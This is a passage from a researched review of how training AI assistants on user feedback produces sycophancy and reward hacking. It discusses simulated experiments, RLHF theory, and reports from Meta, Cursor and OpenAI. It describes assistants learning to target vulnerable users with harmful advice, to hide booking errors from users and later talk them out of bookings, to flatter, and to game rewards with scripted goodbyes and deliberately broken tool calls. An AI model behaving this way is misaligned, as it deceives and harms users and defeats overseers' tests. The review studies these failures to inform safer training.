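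In another test, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target the red group even faster, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. In a further test, nothing in the opening message distinguished the groups, so the assistant had to infer from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gets a higher average rating when the chance that a user is vulnerable exceeds five in nine, so some of the other users would get it by mistake.

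The team trained one model for all users. They expect the problem to be worse if developers fit a separate model to each person, as some methods for personalised rewards do.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The team also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the assistant trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect. It learned this even though the team had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

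Standard tests didn't reveal much either. On two published tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, scores often hardly changed, even when every user in training had been vulnerable. When only 2% had been, the trained model scored the same as the original. This makes sense because the tests contain few users of the kind the assistant had learned to target. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer could easily have concluded that the remedy had worked. A language model acting as judge could recognise the blatant cases, but only in conversations like those used for training, and outsiders rarely have access to these.

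Tests that record only whether a model refused a request can also miss sycophancy, because a user who seeks praise hasn't asked for anything the model should refuse. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models and found that whether the model refused or complied explained just 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. This evidence is limited because a Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked it were Keough, three members of his family and one other person.

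Williams and colleagues also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes it also planned openly to deceive them. Such text doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the team draws no firm conclusion from this apparent evidence of intent.

The feedback is the least realistic part of the experiment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real booking tools don't constantly fail, and that harmful actions wouldn't normally lead to better ratings. They ran no trial with real users, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about addiction, ethically difficult. They argue that only a small minority of users would have to give feedback like this for the harm to occur. That fairly defends the claim that training on user feedback *can* produce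 targeted harm. How often it does so in products depends on how many people reward harmful answers and how easily a model can recognise those people, and the experiment measures neither. Companies do use signals from real users, and Meta has tried love reactions in a live test.

### How preference training can increase sycophancy

Assistants can be sycophantic even without such extreme feedback. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to score highly on a reward model without departing too far from its original behaviour.

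Suppose a user's request expresses a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let *r* be the answer's reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

new probability = original probability × exp(β*r*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the original model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model's rate of agreement is therefore the original model's average of *A* × exp(β*r*), divided by *Z*. Subtracting the original rate, which is the average of *A*, gives

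change in agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*.

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(β*r*). So preference training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement with the false belief is over-represented among the original model's highly rewarded answers. If training is light, agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

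The next step is to trace this difference to the people who compare answers. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Averaging this difference over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correcting one gives the average reward gap. If the average is positive, the reward model has learned to favour agreement.

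Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5, so the reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the gap is the same for every such pair, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power of β. A model that originally agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would do so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5. A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. A model that strongly favored the correct answer before training would change less. If it originally agreed 1% of the time, it would reach only 1.5% at β = 1.

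The reward can favour correction even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement. If people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of choosing agreement is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. Heavy training can reverse this effect, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

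Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

The researchers also generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The definitions nearly guarantee this result, but not fully, because the researchers had measured the reward gap on a different model's answers. A model was also more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it.

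The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect training. It shows how a bias in people's choices can spread to the model, but not how large that bias is. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is largest when the person who wrote a request also rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief may prefer answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users would be a particularly risky training signal, since they always come from the person who asked.

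As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents an increase in such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. But developers would need software that can detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and any flaws in it would make reward hacking more likely.

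### Meta's attempt to locate the source

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three possible sources of sycophancy: people's preferences, the instructions given to AI judges, and the information assistants receive about users. They did the work at Meta, which has its own AI assistant.

They first distinguish warranted from inappropriate agreement. An assistant should agree with someone who says that the Earth orbits the Sun, and it can accept someone's taste in music without argument. Agreement is inappropriate when it validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that should be corrected, qualified or resisted. For example, when a user asks *how* vaccines cause autism, it is inappropriate to reply that the science is complex and still debated, even without saying that vaccines cause autism.

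To apply this distinction, the team had a language model grade each answer. The grade depends on how well supported the user's claim is and how the answer responds to it, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

They then graded answers from three collections of human choices: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website; Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers produced; and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

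| Collection | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People slightly preferred agreeable answers, often when agreement was warranted. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or other people, the gap in favor of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like being agreed with. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result.

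These results are more compatible with the theory than they seem. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example, where the effect ranged from small to very large depending on β. The comparison is rough because Meta's percentages include valid claims, while the theory concerns false ones. Still, a weak preference in the data doesn't guarantee a weak effect on the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined people's choices but didn't train a model on them, so their study doesn't show how much training would amplify the preference.

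Researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rewards from AI judges. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote scoring rubrics for each value. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy with a judge that emphasised it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

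After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the others, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Against a neutral judge, the increase was about 2 points. The difference had nearly doubled since step 500 and was still growing when training ended, so longer training might have increased it further. But of 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, which suggests that the problem lies in how particular rubrics define a good answer.

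### Profiles and memory

The largest effect came from giving a model information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages, each tailored to one of 953 invented people. They gave the messages to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, and varied the material placed before each message.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
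|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation revealing someone's character, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so adding a description of a person is not enough to cause the increase. The increase was the same for claims with high and medium stakes. Models also agreed inappropriately more often with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% for these users and 14% for those who invited criticism.

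The team warns that these effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the invented people express their preferences unusually clearly and the messages are designed to suit them. Some of the extra agreement may also be reasonable, because a profile can make a claim about the user's own life more credible, but the labels for each claim's level of support stay the same.

An earlier study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), collected real conversation histories from 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything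 wrong. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
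| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the accompanying instruction to personalise, more than to the profile's contents. Profiles had a large effect here even though the ten conflicts didn't come from the students' own lives, whereas a mismatched profile had little effect in Meta's study. The instruction could also explain that difference. The sample is small, and the model that judged the answers agreed with human raters 81.5% of the time.

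The students also rated explanations of political topics from two of the models. Access to a student's history brought the explanations closer to the student's politics only if the model had inferred those politics correctly, and the increase was then a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An assistant may therefore become more partisan as it learns more about a user, even if it never tells them that they are right.

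Tests of memory can produce much more alarming figures. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical model among 18 failed 97% of its tests for sycophancy caused by memory. But the team used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The result shows that nearly every model has such a weakness, but gives little indication of how often ordinary users encounter it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports that three widely used memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, may increase sycophancy.

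### What would separate the explanations

Preference training and memory are compatible explanations for sycophancy, because a user profile leads to it only in a model that already tends to please. That tendency could come from preference training, an AI judge, or the text the model first learned from, since people often write to please their readers.

The most direct test would be to give the same matching profiles to one model after each stage of its training: learning from text, learning to follow instructions, and preference training. If the profiles had little effect until the last stage, preference training would be responsible for the model's sensitivity to them. If they already had an effect after the first stage, changing the preference data would be unlikely to remove it. Shapira and colleagues compared versions before and after preference training, but without profiles.

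Researchers could measure the influence of people's choices by training copies of a model on the same comparisons and, in some copies, giving less weight to choices that reward agreement with false claims. If human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, these copies should become less sycophantic than the rest, and the difference should grow with more training. Testing the suspicion about people who rate answers to their own questions would take a different experiment, in which the writer of each question and a stranger rate the same answers. Meta's three collections can't settle this because their questions, answers and instructions to raters all differ.

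Memory experiments would be more useful if they tested the facts in a profile separately from the instruction to personalise. If the instruction causes most of the harm, developers may be able to fix the problem by rewriting a few sentences. If the facts cause most of it, developers may have to withhold the profile when a user needs correcting, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. But the assistant would then have to identify when a memory is useful, such as a user's diet when they ask for a recipe. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this ability by checking whether assistants ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires.

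## What companies' own reports and documents show

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, but companies already have reactions from real ones. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, have each described what happened when they trained an assistant on those reactions.

### Meta's love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get more love reactions. They argue that the usual feedback, from annotators who follow written guidelines, may not reflect what ordinary users care about.

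The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users stayed. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first-day messages had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who arrive enthusiastic may both give more hearts and stay longer.

The team then trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart. The model scored an answer that got a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

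Finally, they trained three versions of the chatbot's language model. In each, they weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and they varied the weight of the love reward across versions. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
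| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The 95% interval for that increase is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version's increase is 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may give many hearts. The smaller increase could therefore be due to chance, while the larger one is probably real. Even if hearts made people stay, the team's estimate implies that so few extra hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

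Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results show losses in both. They describe the aggressive version's helpfulness as 16% lower, though a percentage of such a score means little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's just under 52% of the time. In the safety tests, both versions had 13 or 14 more violations per thousand prompts than the baseline.

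The increase in goodbyes was a case of reward hacking. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye without a pleasant conversation first, using phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only in this version. Yet goodbyes also nearly tripled in the moderate version, and one of its sample answers responds to a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

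Goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. Goodbyes rose by about 2 percentage points as a share of messages. If each was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, they would have increased total hearts by about 2%, but the total rose 28%. The rest probably came from the model's more cheerful tone, which the team found by reading answers and using software that classifies sentiment. Some users may have liked that tone, in which case much of the gain was a real improvement for them. But hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a user may need to hear something unwelcome. The team didn't ask users whether the conversations had helped them or check whether the advice had got worse.

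### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor retrains its models on live use several times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

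0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns to offer nothing when it is unsure. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the reactions for the next step of training.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before with a fifth fewer interruptions. This benefit of learning from live reactions depended on the penalty for rejected suggestions, because a reward that counted only acceptances would have favoured making a suggestion at every opportunity.

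*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Composer, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks that it hasn't obviously got worse and releases it, in a cycle of about five hours. In live tests, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, and it is unclear whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Still, whether an edit survives is a better measure of its value than whether someone clicked "accept".

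Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call effectively earns 0 because the example is discarded. Training therefore makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls become more likely even if training never rewards them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

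Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This is harder to recognise as a hack because asking is often the right thing to do. But the reward never made asking worse than editing, and Jackson and colleagues say that, left unchecked, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

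### When users would notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that real users also make hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Whether this works depends on what the user can see and how they feel about it.

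| Behaviour | What the user can see | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool call | The task failed, but not why | Annoyance |
| Needless question | One question looks careful, but ten look evasive | Approval, then annoyance |
| Working code with a security flaw | Nothing, perhaps for months | Satisfaction |
| Unearned praise | A compliment | Pleasure |

The argument is strongest for failures that frustrate the user immediately, which are common in programming because code often visibly fails to run. Even then, the company has to record the frustration. Users whose tasks ended in broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. For the clarifying questions, Cursor credits its own monitoring rather than complaints.

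A security flaw is different because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a flaw that someone discovers months later can't lower the reward for that edit. The person who discovers it may be a colleague or a customer, whose annoyance Cursor never records. Cursor expects future models to work for hours before a user responds, which would let people judge a complete result. That should help with shoddy work that is visible in the result, but not with flaws that take months to appear.

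Users' reactions offer no protection against praise, because the model is exploiting the pleasure it gives them. Meta's users responded to the goodbyes with hearts instead of reporting a problem, and researchers discovered the hack by reading the conversations.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads "by definition" to a better model. This is true, but whether the reward captures what users want is in doubt.

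### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users extravagantly, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People noticed within days. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

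In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Three days later, it explained in a longer post that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

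Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but an invented example shows how they could do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If one new signal is added with a weight of 0.12, leaving 0.88 for the main reward, the candid answer leads by 0.88 to 0.24. If all three are added at that weight, the main reward's weight drops to 0.64 and the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.64. Testing each signal separately would not have revealed this. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

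The update passed most of its tests:

- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone.
- No test before release specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

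OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. The live trial was not an independent check on the training, because it measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just added ratings to the training reward. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the trial and the reward.

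One likely reason the public noticed what the trial had missed is that people in a trial see only their own answers, and a compliment is pleasant. After the release, users posted their answers online, where everyone could see that ChatGPT was praising people indiscriminately. This partly supports Cursor's view that real users expose hacks, but users caught the flattery because it was so widespread. If the model had flattered only the most receptive 2% of users, as Williams and colleagues' simulated assistant learned to do, other people would have had much less to compare.

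OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, unreliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when live trial results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. In its first post, the company also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and offer users more personalisation.

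Some efforts to reduce sycophancy appear to have worked. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The article also cites outside research that found improvements in later models, including a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London.

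The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company kept it for paying subscribers. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report on the model's final withdrawal in February 2026, notes that only 0.1% of customers still used it, but this was about 800,000 people. They had used the model for months and had to select it manually, so their choice was much more deliberate than a thumbs up. GPT-4o also scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models. A measure of long-term satisfaction would have counted these users as a success, perhaps correctly for many of them. But according to Digital Trends, people have filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they allege GPT-4o caused.

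### What a company can establish about itself

The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. Companies' reports are most credible when they describe failures, because a company gains little by inventing an embarrassing fault. Its engineers also know things about their own reward that no outsider could work out. Meta's goodbyes, Cursor's broken tool calls and OpenAI's flattery are therefore good evidence that training on real users' reactions can lead to reward hacking in a real product, which the simulated experiments could not establish.

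Claims of improvement need more caution, because companies choose which results to publish and outsiders can't rerun the tests. It's also unclear from the reports how common such failures are, since companies that found no problems, or worse ones, may not have published anything. None of the three reports includes a measure of how users' lives went. Cursor's comes closest, since a user keeping a piece of code is at least a sign that it was useful.

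Interviews with staff can fill some of the gaps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account differs from the company's posts in two important ways.

In its first post, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback. But according to four employees, people in the live trial were also more likely to return every day to the flattering version. The company had begun to treat daily or weekly return rates as an important measure, and in this case they were higher for the same version that users rated higher. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people come back to something useful, which is often true, but here people also came back for flattery.

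OpenAI also told users that it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this was the version from late March, which was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The restored version may still have been less flattering than the one it replaced, so the company's statement may have been true, but readers could easily have thought the problem was over.

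The interviews also describe commercial pressure after the rollback. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Anonymous employees may have grievances or see only part of a decision, but four of them described the same trial result, which is harder to dismiss than one person's report. Their account also explains why the company overruled its own testers.

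### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Internal documents are another check on what a company says in public. Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed is a good example because its stated purpose was to improve users' welfare. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands.

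Software can't detect whether an interaction is meaningful, so staff had to choose weights for likes, comments and other reactions. CNN Business, in a report carried by KEYT, quotes an internal note from 21 December 2017 in which the writer recalls asking how rigorous research could determine the relative weight of a like and a comment "in a little over one month". Choosing these weights was the same decision as choosing *w* in Ana's example, and it affected everyone's Facebook feed. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that significant research had gone into the change, that the company had tested several versions, and that the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

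Publishers soon complained. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post that had people arguing about race while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers, and he blamed the new ranking. *The Wall Street Journal* found his email quoted in internal documents, and its report is in the US Congress's hearing papers (2021). The *Journal* noted that BuzzFeed had an interest in opposing any change that reduced its audience.

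Data from outside the company suggested the same thing. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, which indicated that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics. But NewsWhip couldn't observe the same year with the old weights, so its comparison over time can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the news itself.

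The fivefold weight that Facebook once gave emoji reactions also applied to angry ones. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook's researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political material or low-quality news. Reducing the weight of the angry emoji limited the spread of such posts. In surveys, people also said they disliked seeing the angry emoji on their own posts. Facebook later cut the emoji's weight to zero.

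In this episode, Facebook treated a sign of anger as a sign of value, but it discovered the mistake through research and surveys and corrected it. The correction was simple because all users shared one set of weights.

When the *Journal* published its findings in 2021, Facebook defended the 2018 change and said that partisan divisions had a longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. This answers the charge that Facebook created those divisions, but not the narrower charge that the new weights favored posts that provoked arguments, which the angry-emoji research supports. Leaked documents are also limited as evidence, because someone chose which ones to leak, and a memo raising concerns may record one team's view that others had good reasons to reject.

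### The Los Angeles trial

Unlike a company report or a leak, a trial can make executives answer questions from an opponent. In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She claimed that the apps had addicted her and contributed to her depression, distress about her appearance and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Because US law generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts, the case concerned the design of the apps.

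CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* describes Kaley's testimony that she spent all day on social media and got a "rush" from likes and notifications. Lawyers asked Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, whether their companies had deliberately tried to increase the time people spent on the apps. Zuckerberg testified that Instagram's minimum age of 13 was hard to enforce because a meaningful number of people lie about their age.

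The jury also saw internal Meta documents. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps. These documents are strong evidence that Meta wanted to attract children and knew how often some under-age users came back. The return rate is weaker evidence of compulsion, since children also return to an app because their friends are there. It is also a poor measure of whether Instagram is good for them, because few people would trust an 11-year-old to judge that.

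Meta and YouTube denied causing Kaley's problems and pointed to her family history, her difficulties at home and school, and her learning disabilities. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, but one former therapist testified that activity on the apps could "make or break her mood". According to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026), the defence also questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid. YouTube's owner, Google, argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

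The companies' lawyers also argued that Kaley had used the apps to cope with or escape from her troubles. This is a serious alternative explanation, because if unhappy people turn to their phones for relief, heavy use and unhappiness will go together even if the apps do no harm, or do some good. But the apps could still be harmful, since something that brings relief for an hour can make matters worse over several years.

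On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately of the risks to minors. The decision was not unanimous. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud".

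The verdict concerns harm to one person, so it doesn't show how the apps affect the average teenager. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the recommender, because Kaley's complaints also covered notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. But it matters well beyond her case, which was a bellwether, or test case, for thousands of similar lawsuits. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state child-exploitation laws. Meta said it would appeal that decision too.

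In June, a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn Kaley's verdict against Meta and Google, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies have since appealed, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

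## Experiments on people who use agreeable assistants

Researchers who randomly assign people to different assistants can compare outcomes between groups, which a court case about one user can't do. Their experiments test whether people prefer assistants that leave them, or the people around them, worse off.

### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. A model can do this without agreeing with anything the user says. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user but still flatters them.

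The team used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, where people's own replies endorsed the action 39% of the time.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly, all of which readers had decided against the writer. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents. The models endorsed 47%.

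The Decoder describes a post from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that parks omit bins so that visitors take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the writer, "your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

The paper's headline claim is that models endorse users' actions "49% more often" than people do. For general advice the figure is 48%, which could mean that people endorse 39% of actions and models about 58%. But the paper's chart labels the 48% as the difference from the human rate in percentage points, which would put the models at 87%. The Reddit result is clearer, although the human rate there is zero only because the team chose posts that readers had condemned. Reddit's readers can also be wrong, but the result held when the team used paid raters' judgements instead.

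### Less willing to apologise

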